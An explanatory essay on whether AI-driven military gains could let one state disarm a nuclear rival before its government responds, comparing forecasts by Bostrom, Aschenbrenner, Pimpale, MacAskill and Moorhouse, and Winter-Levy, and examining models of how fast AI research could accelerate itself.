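# Whether AI-driven military gains could outrun governments' decisions

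## What does it mean to outrun a government?

The idea that AI could let one state outrun another comes from a debate about how states will compete over advanced AI. Some writers argue that a state whose AI systems speed up their own development could gain a military capability that even a nuclear-armed rival could not resist. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes two of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dan Hendrycks. They call this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. The capability would have to arrive before the rival's government has noticed, decided and acted, because a rival that saw it coming could probably do something about it.

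*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a critique of racing towards superintelligent AI, gives two conditions for such an advantage. The leap in military capability has to be extremely fast, because rivals facing gradual gains could use their own programmes to keep rough parity. It also has to undermine nuclear deterrence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that sceptics doubt the leap would be so fast, because even a brilliant idea still has to get through procurement and production.

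### What nuclear forces protect, and how

A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. When two rivals both have this capability, a first strike by either would be suicidal, and neither needs as many missiles as the other. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon explains that this changed so much because an attacker once had to beat an army before it could destroy the cities behind it, and a nuclear-armed state does not. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a minuscule economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

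The forces survive in different ways. Silos sit at known positions, but they are hardened, so an attacker needs almost a direct hit on each. They can also fire within minutes, while a land-based missile takes just under 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. That allows launch on warning, a policy of firing nuclear missiles once an attack is detected, before it lands. Mobile launchers are large trucks that carry missiles and survive by hiding and moving. But Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* points out that Russia and China keep theirs in garrison in peacetime, so they need enough warning to disperse. Submarines are the hardest to find, because seawater blocks radar, the search area runs to tens of millions of square miles, and modern boats are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told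 80,000 Hours that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

A disarming strike is an attack meant to destroy or disable a rival's nuclear forces so that it cannot inflict unacceptable damage in return. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists what such a strike requires. The attacker must simultaneously beat or blind the warning system, sink every submarine within minutes, catch the mobile launchers, destroy the silos, and intercept whatever is still launched. Its leaders must also be willing to break the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Cutting the links between a government and its forces might delay retaliation, but states have planned for that. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister for use if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system, Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leaders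 were killed.

Destroying every launcher "all at the same time" is demanding. If an imaginary rival had 200 separate launchers, and an attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest, the chance of destroying all 200 would be 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 percent. At 99.9 percent per launcher, it would be about 82 percent, which still leaves nearly one chance in five of nuclear retaliation. Real failures would not be independent (one bad sensor could spoil many shots at once), so the true figure could be higher or lower. Fearon makes the more damaging point that nobody could know the percentages. The operation would happen once, against one opponent, and no state can rehearse it for real.

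Strategists disagree about how many surviving warheads are too many. The dominant academic view, as Winter-Levy summarises it, is that destroying 90 percent of an arsenal gains an attacker little, because the remaining 10 percent would be devastating. The damage limitation school, which has long shaped US policy, holds that losing two cities is far less bad than losing twenty. A capability good enough for the second school would therefore arrive sooner than one good enough for the first.

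### Two kinds of loop

The leader's speed comes from recursive AI research, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research faster. Most of the literature calls this recursive self-improvement. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "self" loosely, counting an AI that builds an entirely new system as well as one that edits its own files. Definitions also differ on how much of the work the AI must do. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies the term even when AI only facilitates its own research and development, while Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for a system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that "we are not there yet" by that stricter standard.

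An intelligence explosion is a very rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems doing research to improve AI. The mathematician I. J. Good, who introduced the phrase in 1965, was too quick to conclude that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that even full automation of AI research can fail to produce one if good ideas get harder to find or computing power runs short. In the paper's model, progress accelerates by itself only if making AI algorithms 1 percent more efficient raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1 percent, with human labour and computing power held fixed.

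The rival also has a decision loop, which is the set of steps by which a government notices a change, understands it, chooses a response and orders it. The idea began in air-to-air combat. In *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, the US Air Force colonel Boyd urged fighters to get inside the opponent's cycle of observation, orientation, decision and action. INFORMS (2010), the society for operations research, calls the common summary, "the shorter loop always wins", an over-simplification. Boyd wanted a fighter to shorten its own decision time and also lengthen the adversary's by obscuring what the adversary could observe. A state that hides its progress slows its rival's decisions and gains time without working any faster.

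### The two sums

Winter-Levy describes the critical question as how fast AI progress turns into military advantage compared with how fast the threatened states adapt. Both processes consist of steps, and the comparison is fair only if both are timed from the day the leader begins AI-accelerated military research.

The leader's first step is research (R), which ends when somebody has an idea that ought to work. Design and testing (D) turns the idea into a system that people can rely on. Building and deployment (B) covers factories, production, and getting the equipment where it is needed with crews who can run it. Authorisation (A) is the time the leader's own government needs to believe in the capability, fit it into its plans and approve its use. The steps after research are easy to underrate. Fearon observes that if an AI had a brilliant idea for drone swarms, the idea would still need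 factories and "a thousand tiny policy decisions", and then thousands more once a military had to operate the swarms. The leader's total time is the sum of the four steps.

The rival's response time is the sum of the time it takes to notice the leader's programme (N), choose a response (C) and field a countermeasure (F). N starts on the leader's first day, even if there is nothing yet to see, so it includes any time the programme stays secret. Some programmes are much easier to hide than others. Other states can observe sensors spread across an ocean, whereas better software for reading intelligence that the leader already collects might leave no outward sign. C is the time ministers and generals take to agree on what they are seeing and what to do about it.

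F depends heavily on which countermeasure the rival picks. New submarines take years, while netting over roads and decoy trucks take far less time. The rival doesn't need AI as good as the leading state's to use these faster measures, because they only have to create enough doubt about a strike's success that no leader would gamble on one. Some of the fastest measures are also the most dangerous. Goldstein and Salib (2025) suggest in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that frightened states might pass launch authority down the chain of command or build automatic retaliation systems, and that either step would raise the risk of an accidental or rogue launch.

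The leader outruns the rival if

R + D + B + A < N + C + F

and otherwise the rival has its countermeasure in place by the time the capability is ready. Arms-control specialists have long used a similar test. One of the questions that The Foreign Service Journal (2009) lists for judging whether a treaty is verifiable is whether a state that catches a violation can still reverse the damage in time.

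### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that the leader needs 6 months for research, 12 for design and testing, 30 for building and 6 for authorisation, or 54 months in all. The rival needs 18 months to notice, 6 to choose a countermeasure and 18 to field it, or 42 months in all, so it is ready a year before the leader.

If AI makes research ten times faster, R falls from 6 months to about 18 days and the leader's total falls to 48.6 months, but the rival is still ready more than six months before the leader. Even instant research would save the leader only 6 months. The table changes one term at a time by a factor of two, always in the leader's favour.

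| Change (months) | Leader's total | Rival's total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 42 | Rival ready 12 months early |
| R from 6 to 3 | 51 | 42 | Rival ready 9 months early |
| D from 12 to 6 | 48 | 42 | Rival ready 6 months early |
| B from 30 to 15 | 39 | 42 | Leader outruns rival by 3 months |
| A from 6 to 3 | 51 | 42 | Rival ready 9 months early |
| N from 18 to 36 | 54 | 60 | Leader outruns rival by 6 months |
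| C from 6 to 12 | 54 | 48 | Rival ready 6 months early |
| F from 18 to 36 | 54 | 60 | Leader outruns rival by 6 months |

On the leader's side, only building changes the outcome when its time is halved, because it is the longest step. On the rival's side, slow noticing and slow fielding hurt the rival equally. The ranking would change with different invented numbers, but speeding up a step can never save more time than the step took, while a delay has no upper limit. A leader can therefore gain more from a rival that fails to notice for years than from speeding up its own research by any amount.

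The table also treats the seven terms as independent, and they probably aren't. In the example, N is 18 months, the same as R plus D, which is what one would expect if the rival sees nothing until construction begins. If that is why N is 18 months, faster research brings forward the day the rival notices by as much as it brings forward the weapon. R and D then cancel out, and the comparison depends only on whether B + A is less than C + F. In the example, B + A is 36 months and C + F is 24, so speeding up research or design doesn't change the result, but halving B still does.

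The opposite case is a capability that needs almost no construction. If B is only one month, the leader's total drops to 25 months, well below the rival's 42. With so little construction to observe, the rival also loses its best clue, so N may grow. If such a capability can exist, this case should worry a nuclear-armed government most.

### Moves and counter-moves

The main simplification is that the two sums cover only a single round. Real rivals respond to each other's moves repeatedly, and Winter-Levy describes the past 80 years of nuclear deterrence as a sequence of this kind.

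More rounds can reverse the result. In the original example, the rival has its countermeasure in place at month 42. Suppose the leader spots it at once and takes 15 months, until month 57, to find a way around it. The rival is now fully alert, so assume it notices this work and chooses a response immediately. If its next countermeasure also takes 18 months to field, it will be ready at month 60. The rival, which won the first round by a year, loses the second by three months. A milder version of this happened during the Cold War. For parts of the 1960s to the 1980s, the Soviet Union was slow to quieten its submarines and change how it used them, and the US Navy became good at tracking them, though never good enough for a disarming strike.

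Cost matters more with each round, because both sides have to keep paying. Pimpale uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends on an extra weapon with what the other must spend to neutralise it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the side building missiles can keep going longer. Pimpale expects AI to cut the leader's costs until the ratio reverses in its favour. A rival could then respond promptly every time and still lose, because it could not afford to continue.

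A rival can also start work on a countermeasure before the leader starts its research, in which case part of F is already over when that research begins. Russia, for example, appears to have developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield would stop, partly because it worried about American missile defence. Advanced AI did not prompt that work.

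## Who makes the argument, and what exactly do they claim?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this debate much of its vocabulary in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He asked how long it would take to get from AI roughly as capable as a person to superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any person, and he called this transition a takeoff. Later writers have given estimates from months to several years, but these are hard to compare because they measure different periods. Some start at human-level AI, and others start when one country is far enough ahead of another. Some measure a lead, which is the time between one state reaching a given level of AI and its rival reaching it.

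### How much time does a takeoff leave?

Bostrom distinguished three takeoff speeds, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the duration of each. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

In a slow takeoff, governments would have time to negotiate treaties and replace whole classes of submarine. A moderate takeoff would leave time for some decisions but not for much construction, so a state could disperse its mobile launchers but probably couldn't design and launch a new submarine. In a fast takeoff, people could rely only on preparations they had already made. A reader's 2020 summary of *Superintelligence* quotes Bostrom's line about this case: "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." The takeoff would end while the rival was still in its first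 step, noticing (N).

Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. He defined the rate of improvement as the effort going into improving the AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. If the effort doubles while the difficulty halves, the AI improves four times as fast. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, he expected the effort to grow because human-level AI would attract money and talent, and later the AI would do much of the work itself. The guide also expresses doubt about the argument. It describes the most controversial step as the assumption that fast early progress will either explode by itself or soon reach the point where the AI drives most of its own improvement.

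Even if Bostrom was right about the speed, his timeline doesn't settle whether one state can outrun another, because it ends at superintelligence. A state that has superintelligence still has to design, test, build and authorise whatever it would use. According to *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of the book, Bostrom also defined a decisive strategic advantage as enough technological superiority "to achieve complete world domination". A state could fall well short of that and still be able to disarm one nuclear rival.

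Turning a good idea into a working device takes experiments, and greater intelligence may not shorten them much. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) uses a simulation to compare a superintelligent agent with an ordinary one on tasks that involve testing hypotheses. On a hard task full of unproductive hypotheses, the superintelligent agent finished 7.5 times faster, but it still took 13 steps, compared with 12 on an otherwise identical task with fewer dead ends. The ratio was large because the ordinary agent wasted so much time, taking about 98 steps (7.5 times 13). If each step were a two-month sea trial, the superintelligent agent would need 26 months. Anyone who expects a fast takeoff to produce new hardware therefore has to explain how the experiments could be done quickly, and a large speedup over an ordinary agent doesn't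 explain that.

A takeoff could also be fast inside a laboratory and slow everywhere else. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* separates gains in capability from their spread through the economy. If capability jumps but spreads slowly, outsiders see little until the developer decides to deploy it. A rival could lose months or years this way even if nobody tried to hide anything.

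### A lead of months or a lead of years

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied Bostrom's question to the United States and China. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he argues that the first state to get superintelligence would have billions of automated scientists and engineers. If it set them to work on weapons, he says, it could make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

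Aschenbrenner's main comparison is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a US-led coalition beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner estimates that the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and he thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive.

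The example supports him on one point that he doesn't press. Iraq knew the coalition was coming but could not field an answer to stealth aircraft and guided weapons in time. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The American weapons were also already in service, so the war shows what a technological gap does once a state has built the equipment, but not how quickly a state can open such a gap.

Aschenbrenner discusses nuclear weapons separately. He expects better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, huge numbers of tiny drones to sabotage nuclear forces from inside enemy territory, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. To show what missile defence can already do, he cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders reportedly stopped 99 percent of 300 missiles. At the same success rate, three of 300 nuclear warheads would get through.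 He thinks older militaries would become hopelessly outclassed in "a matter of years" and that "a couple years of lead" would mean complete dominance.

He then gives a much shorter time. If the intelligence explosion is rapid, he writes, a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, because a few months might separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. The leader might not even need to deploy its new systems widely. This version relies on different capabilities:

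- hacking good enough to shut down a rival's military
- "more limited" drone swarms that threaten its leaders
- advanced biological weapons

Aschenbrenner is less sure of this version, and he hedges it with "plausible" and "perhaps".

Most of these capabilities wouldn't disarm a nuclear state. The claim about "mere months" doesn't include ocean sensors or a missile shield. Killing a government's leaders would leave its submarines intact, and a British captain would still have the prime minister's sealed letter of instructions. A state that threatened a nuclear-armed rival with disease would face a nuclear threat in return. Only hacking could replace a disarming strike, and it would have to stop every surviving crew from firing. Against a nuclear-armed rival, then, the "mere months" claim is almost entirely about cyber operations. Only the claim about years includes a way to find the submarines.

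The length of a lead is also different from the time it takes to use one. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader needs 36 months to turn superintelligence into a usable, authorised capability, and that the rival does nothing useful until it has its own superintelligence, then needs 18 months to field a countermeasure. If the leader is 24 months ahead, the rival will be ready after 42 months, six months after the leader. If the leader is only three months ahead, the rival will be ready after 21 months, 15 months before the leader. For the three-month lead to be decisive, the leader would have to be ready in less than 21 months. The example also favours the leader, because a real rival could start on decoys and netting long before it had superintelligence.

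A footnote in *Situational Awareness* suggests that Aschenbrenner also expects such a delay. He predicts a limited window in which states will want to disable a rival's AI computing clusters before the rival gains "a sufficient physical advantage", such as an impenetrable missile defence. If superintelligence were enough by itself, there would be no such window.

He is much more confident that a lead would matter than that anyone would have one. He thinks China can make good enough chips, build power stations faster than the United States and steal the rest. If China stole a trained AI that could do AI research, it could start its own intelligence explosion, and the American lead would nearly vanish. He also wants the leader to be able to use some of its lead for safety, perhaps by pausing for six months partway through the explosion. That would use up a quarter of a two-year lead and wipe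 out a three-month lead.

In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) group Aschenbrenner's essay with the scenario *AI 2027* because both examine how rapid progress could turn even a small initial lead into a decisive advantage. They add that *Superintelligence Strategy*, a proposal for a new security regime, goes further and treats the prospect of one state's dominance as an unacceptable threat.

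The date when superintelligence arrives matters less here than one might expect, although scenarios like *AI 2027* get most of their attention for their dates. If it arrives in 2032 instead of 2027, the contest between the leader and its rival starts five years later, which helps the rival only if it spends that time preparing.

### When technology speeds up and people don't

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) focus on the people who have to make the decisions. They ask the reader to imagine everything that happened between 1925 and 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real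 negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "filled with far more risks".

If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course, only faster. But AI wouldn't speed up people very much, or institutions that run on fixed schedules. So MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a second version, in which technology changes as much as it did over the century, but everybody is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, a tenth of the normal time. They accept that AI advisers might help significantly, but still expect human brains and institutional schedules to slow decisions down.

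They think a century of progress in under a decade is likely once AI can substitute for human researchers (whether AI research can accelerate that fast is a separate question). They expect progress to be uneven, with mathematics and computer science moving quickly and fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments lagging.

In the first section's invented example, the rival took 42 months to notice, choose and field a countermeasure. If the leader's technology advances at ten times the normal pace, as in the thought experiment, the leader gains 35 years of progress in that time, while a rival advancing at the normal pace gains three and a half. The 31.5-year gap is a little larger than the one Aschenbrenner sees between the coalition and Iraq. This is probably the best argument that an ordinary bureaucratic delay could become a military disaster.

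But the leader would still have to turn 35 years of discoveries into equipment and persuade its own ministers to use it. Those ministers, too, would in effect be awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly worry that *all* governments will handle the changes badly, and they do not try to show that one government will beat another. Their argument gives as much reason to expect a long A, the leader's time to authorise, as a long C, the rival's time to choose a response.

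### Claims that don't need superintelligence

Pimpale assumes less capable AI than Aschenbrenner does, but still estimates two to five years "from achieving a sufficient AI lead". In this mid-2030s scenario, AI can do most programming and almost all office work that takes little expertise, but it isn't necessarily superintelligent, and human engineers do whatever it does badly. The leading country, either the United States or China, uses cheap AI labour to design and produce satellites that track submarines and launchers, more accurate missiles, and interceptors for whatever survives the first strike. Better robots would help, but Pimpale doesn't assume them.

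The estimate is in years partly because a weapons programme takes more than thinking. Pimpale concedes that even an infinitely capable AI would at some point stop speeding up the programme, because progress would depend on people running experiments.

The weak point is the word "sufficient", because Pimpale deliberately doesn't fix the size of the lead and says only that a smaller one makes the task harder. That makes it difficult to know when the two to five years begin. Pimpale puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. If the lead stayed that size, China would have AI as good as the leader's starting systems seven months into a programme lasting 24 to 60 months, and could use that AI for its own defence during the remaining 17 to 53. So the estimate works only if the lead grows well beyond its present size. Pimpale thinks it could, because better AI helps to build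 better AI, and because governments may restrict how freely researchers carry secrets between companies.

The estimate also depends on what the rival is doing. A strike is easiest as a surprise in peacetime, before mobile launchers have dispersed and while only a handful of submarines are at sea. It would be much harder if the rival had raised its alert level. Pimpale considers a leader that builds in secret and one that builds openly in the hope that its rival will give in. Secrecy keeps the rival from preparing, but one good spy could ruin the plan. An open build-up gives the rival time to work on countermeasures, and Pimpale admits that keeping the ability to retaliate tends to be much easier than building a defence against retaliation. The argument then depends on the leader getting around each countermeasure faster than the rival can produce the next one.

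Pruet and colleagues use the example of the Columbia class, the twelve submarines the United States plans to build to carry its nuclear missiles. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040 the science would have made a century of normal progress, reaching the level otherwise expected in 2130. The designers would have made the submarines quiet enough for the sensing expected during their service lives. But before the last one goes on its first deployment, sensing would be 50 years beyond the level expected at the end of its life, which these figures imply is around 2080.

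The paper presents this as an illustration and does not predict when it might happen, but calls it "not purely speculative". Researchers have long tried to use AI to pick out a submarine's faint magnetic trace from background noise and to combine signals from different kinds of sensor. AI has also begun to show promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic detectors more practical. Nobody had confirmed a breakthrough when the paper came out in February 2026.

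The example shows how badly a 40-year procurement plan fits a fast-moving science, but it is weaker evidence that anyone could find the submarines, because a century of sensing science would still have to be turned into a network of sensors in the water. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours about an assessment by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. Stefanick's estimate takes moves and counter-moves into account, so a tenfold speed-up in sensing progress would cut the 20 years to two only if the submarines' owners didn't speed up at all.

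### What decides between them

Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who worked on technology competition with China, don't give a number. They compare the leader's speed with the rival's, so a state could become vulnerable even if AI doesn't improve extraordinarily fast. A government that is slow for ordinary bureaucratic reasons could leave an opportunity for a rival whose AI was improving quite gradually.

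Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect most such windows to stay closed, because nuclear-armed states care enormously about the survival of their forces and many countermeasures are cheap. Even after an overnight breakthrough, the leading state would have to test the new capability and rewrite its plans, and Winter-Levy calls the length of that delay "an unknowable question". But Lalwani says a very fast takeoff could change the whole calculation, and that governments should prepare for one even if they think it unlikely.

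The disagreement with Aschenbrenner is therefore narrower than it first looks. He writes at length about the leader's speed, and he expects China to make an extraordinary effort to catch up in AI, but he says very little about what China's nuclear forces would do in the meantime. Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe how a state could protect each of those forces.

Aschenbrenner and Winter-Levy disagree mainly about how much weight to give inventions that nobody can describe yet. Aschenbrenner thinks the most important weapons will come from "completely new paradigms we can't yet begin to imagine". Winter-Levy grants that AI might invent entirely new ways of finding submarines, but sets the possibility aside because it's hard to reason about. Netting and decoys work against sensors that people understand. Nobody knows whether they would work against something unknown, and neither side has evidence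 that could settle it.

The table puts the claims side by side.

| Author | Claimed time | When the clock starts | Route to advantage | Assumption about the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, fast takeoff | Minutes to days | Human-level AI | Superintelligence itself | Has only the preparations it made earlier |
| Bostrom, moderate takeoff | Months to years | Human-level AI | Superintelligence itself | Has time for some decisions |
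| Aschenbrenner, short version | A lead of "mere months" | Leader reaches superintelligence | Hacking, limited drone swarms, biological weapons | Has roughly human-level AI |
| Aschenbrenner, long version | A lead of one to three years | Leader reaches superintelligence | Decades of military research, robot factories, sensors, missile defence | Its military stays at the old level |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | A century of technology in under ten years | AI can substitute for human researchers | Faster progress in general | Decides no faster than today, like everybody else |
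| Pimpale | Two to five years | Leader has a "sufficient" AI lead | Cheap satellites and interceptors, accurate missiles | Slower to adapt, and easiest to strike when not on alert |
| Pruet and colleagues | A century of undersea sensing in ten years | 2030, as an illustration | Finding submarines | Keeps to its existing submarine plans |
| Winter-Levy and Lalwani | None given | AI begins to threaten a rival's forces | Depends on the technology | Adapts, at a speed that varies between states |

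### The authors' interests

Several of these people have something to gain if others believe them. Aschenbrenner has the most obvious financial stake, because he has an investment firm that bets on AI. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, quotes him telling an interviewer, "If AGI were priced in tomorrow, you could maybe make 100x." (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) An essay that convinces investors AGI is coming could help raise the value of his firm's investments. But he also wants the US government to absorb the leading AI companies, which isn't what one would expect from someone who only wanted those companies' shares to rise.

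Pruet and colleagues wrote for OpenAI, which builds the technology they describe. They conclude that governments need better information from the AI laboratories, including OpenAI. A company also looks more important if its product could upset the nuclear balance, although saying so invites regulation. The paper relies partly on interviews with senior national security figures, many of whom thought the deciding factor would be whether militaries could absorb AI at all. Pruet and colleagues included this finding even though it is awkward for a company that sells AI.

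The other authors' stakes are more professional than financial. Pimpale works on AI policy as a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, and previously worked at a startup that made training environments for AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote for Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI, and they argue that the world should prepare for it now. Winter-Levy specialises in the overlap between AI and national security. He and Lalwani recommend more dialogue between AI experts and nuclear experts, which would presumably create more work for people in their field.

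Aschenbrenner is the only one of these writers whose forecasts are old and specific enough to check. Dubach compared them with events up to May 2026 and found that most of the technical forecasts had held up or were on course. For example, Aschenbrenner had predicted that AI would master a hard set of graduate-level science questions within a generation or two of models, and the best score rose from about 60 percent to 94 percent in two years. The political forecasts did much worse. Congress hadn't appropriated trillions of dollars, the AI companies hadn't merged into a national project, and the United States had loosened its controls on chip exports when he had expected it to tighten them. Some of his deadlines, however, run to the end of the decade.

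Dubach checked no forecasts about disarming a nuclear state, so the record can't confirm the military claim. It does show that the forecaster judged the pace of the technology well but overestimated how quickly the US government would act on it. The United States is also the country he wants to see in the lead.

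## How fast could AI research speed itself up?

Research (R) is the first of the leader's four steps, and it took six months in the first section's invented example. How much AI could shorten it depends on how good the leader's AI systems are when the military research begins and how quickly they improve during it. Forecasters often simplify the second question by assuming that AI does all AI research and that the leader can't get more chips. If progress still speeds up under those conditions, AI can accelerate its own improvement without waiting for new chip factories.

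### A feedback loop with one number in it

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) begins with a toy model in which one AI system writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two systems. But good ideas get harder to find. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. Progress slows, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle, because the number of papers needed triples each time while the number of systems only doubles.

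If the number of papers needed for each doubling of efficiency rises by only half each time, from 2 to 3 to 4.5, progress speeds up. The doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and then a little over one month. If this pattern continued forever, efficiency would become infinite at the end of the eighth month. That can't happen, so a limit outside the model must at some point stop the acceleration.

The full model replaces the papers with a number called r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort put into it so far doubles. If r is 2, doubling the total effort makes the software four times as efficient, and if r is 0.5, the total effort has to quadruple to double efficiency. Eth and Davidson treat a gain in capability as equal to the gain in efficiency that would add the same amount of useful work.

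One doubling of efficiency needs 1/r doublings of total effort, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. The AI workforce has also doubled since then, so it gets through the work twice as fast. Dividing by two gives

time for the next doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × time for the last one

The multiplier is about 0.71 when r is 2, exactly 1 when r is 1, and 2 when r is 0.5. An r of 1 is the dividing line between a fizzle and an explosion. In the table, the first doubling in each case takes twelve months.

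| Doubling | Months if r = 0.5 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 24 | 12 | 8.5 |
| Third | 48 | 12 | 6 |
| Fourth | 96 | 12 | 4.2 |
| Fifth | 192 | 12 | 3 |
| Total | 372 | 60 | 33.7 |

Five doublings make the software 32 times as efficient. That takes 31 years if r is 0.5 and less than three years if r is 2.

The starting speed matters as much as r. Eth and Davidson imagine that the first doubling takes one month. With r = 0.7, which is a fizzle, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in under a year, which would still worry a rival government. With r = 3, those four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

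Eth and Davidson base their one-month starting figure on a rough argument that they call speculation. They estimate that human researchers were already doubling AI efficiency about every six months. The chips that train a leading model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expect that number to reach many millions within a few years. But the first systems able to replace human researchers might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million copies would at first do the work of only a few thousand experts.

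### Is r above one?

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. If efficiency doubles every six months, r is above 1 only when research effort takes longer than six months to double.

Eth and Davidson conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts r above 1. Some of their evidence comes from image recognition, where the computing power needed to run a leading system at the same level of performance fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months.

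The estimate's weak point is that it measures research effort by the number of human researchers in the field. Those researchers also had more computing power each year, as the amount used to train leading systems has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. If the extra computing power produced some of the gains, attributing them all to researchers makes r too high.

Better data may cause a similar problem. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of the public methods and public data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, doubling every 13 months. That is much slower than Eth and Davidson's six months, although the experiment used far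 less computing power than a commercial laboratory would. AI systems could presumably learn to filter data as well as people do, but some of the improvement came from broader collections of web pages, which AI systems can't expand through reasoning alone.

In November 2026, Davidson took up another objection in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* Many algorithms help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. The paper gives the invented example of a method that improves efficiency by 1.1 times in a small run and by 4 times in a run 100,000 times larger. Past estimates of r include the benefit of moving to ever larger runs, but an explosion on fixed chips wouldn't have that benefit.

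Davidson accepts that this lowers r but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably compare algorithms every few months, and training runs don't grow very much in that time. In another invented example, a company measures a gain of about 3.3 times over a year, but only 2.5 times with computing power held fixed. That is a reduction of about a quarter on a logarithmic scale, which is the scale that matters for r. An r of 2 would stay well above 1, but an r of 1.2 would fall to about 0.9, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating. The effect is therefore safe to ignore only if r starts well above 1, and Davidson asks AI companies to publish the data that would show whether it does.

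If r is high enough, Davidson's model produces an explosion within a year. On a chart that extends beyond a millionfold improvement, the curves for r above 1 turn sharply upwards five to eight months after AI takes over the research, while those for r below 1 climb slowly. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall eventually as software approaches physical limits, so a real explosion would level off. The model doesn't determine whether that would happen after a tenfold improvement or a millionfold one.

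### Experiments need chips

The main objection is that AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which requires chips. A laboratory that adds a million AI researchers without adding chips gets more ideas but can't run more experiments.

Cotra (2026) quantifies the objection in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. The essay assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. Ten times the labour with the same computing power would then make discovery only about 3.2 times as fast.

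This assumption changes the threshold for an explosion, which now requires r to be above 2. Each doubling of efficiency still doubles the AI workforce, but if the number of experiments stays fixed, research goes only 1.41 times as fast. The multiplier becomes 2^(1/r − 1/2). With r = 2, it is exactly 1, so every doubling takes twelve months.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need. If each doubling of efficiency halves that requirement, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments on the same chips, and the threshold goes back to 1.

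Algorithmic progress has made experiments and training runs more efficient before, which supports their view. But some experiments may have to stay large. In Davidson's example, a laboratory that tested the new method only in small runs would see a gain of 1.1 times and might well drop it. If experiments gain efficiency more slowly than software improves, the threshold value of r for an explosion lies between 1 and 2, so the modest values that would be enough in the simple model may not be enough in practice.

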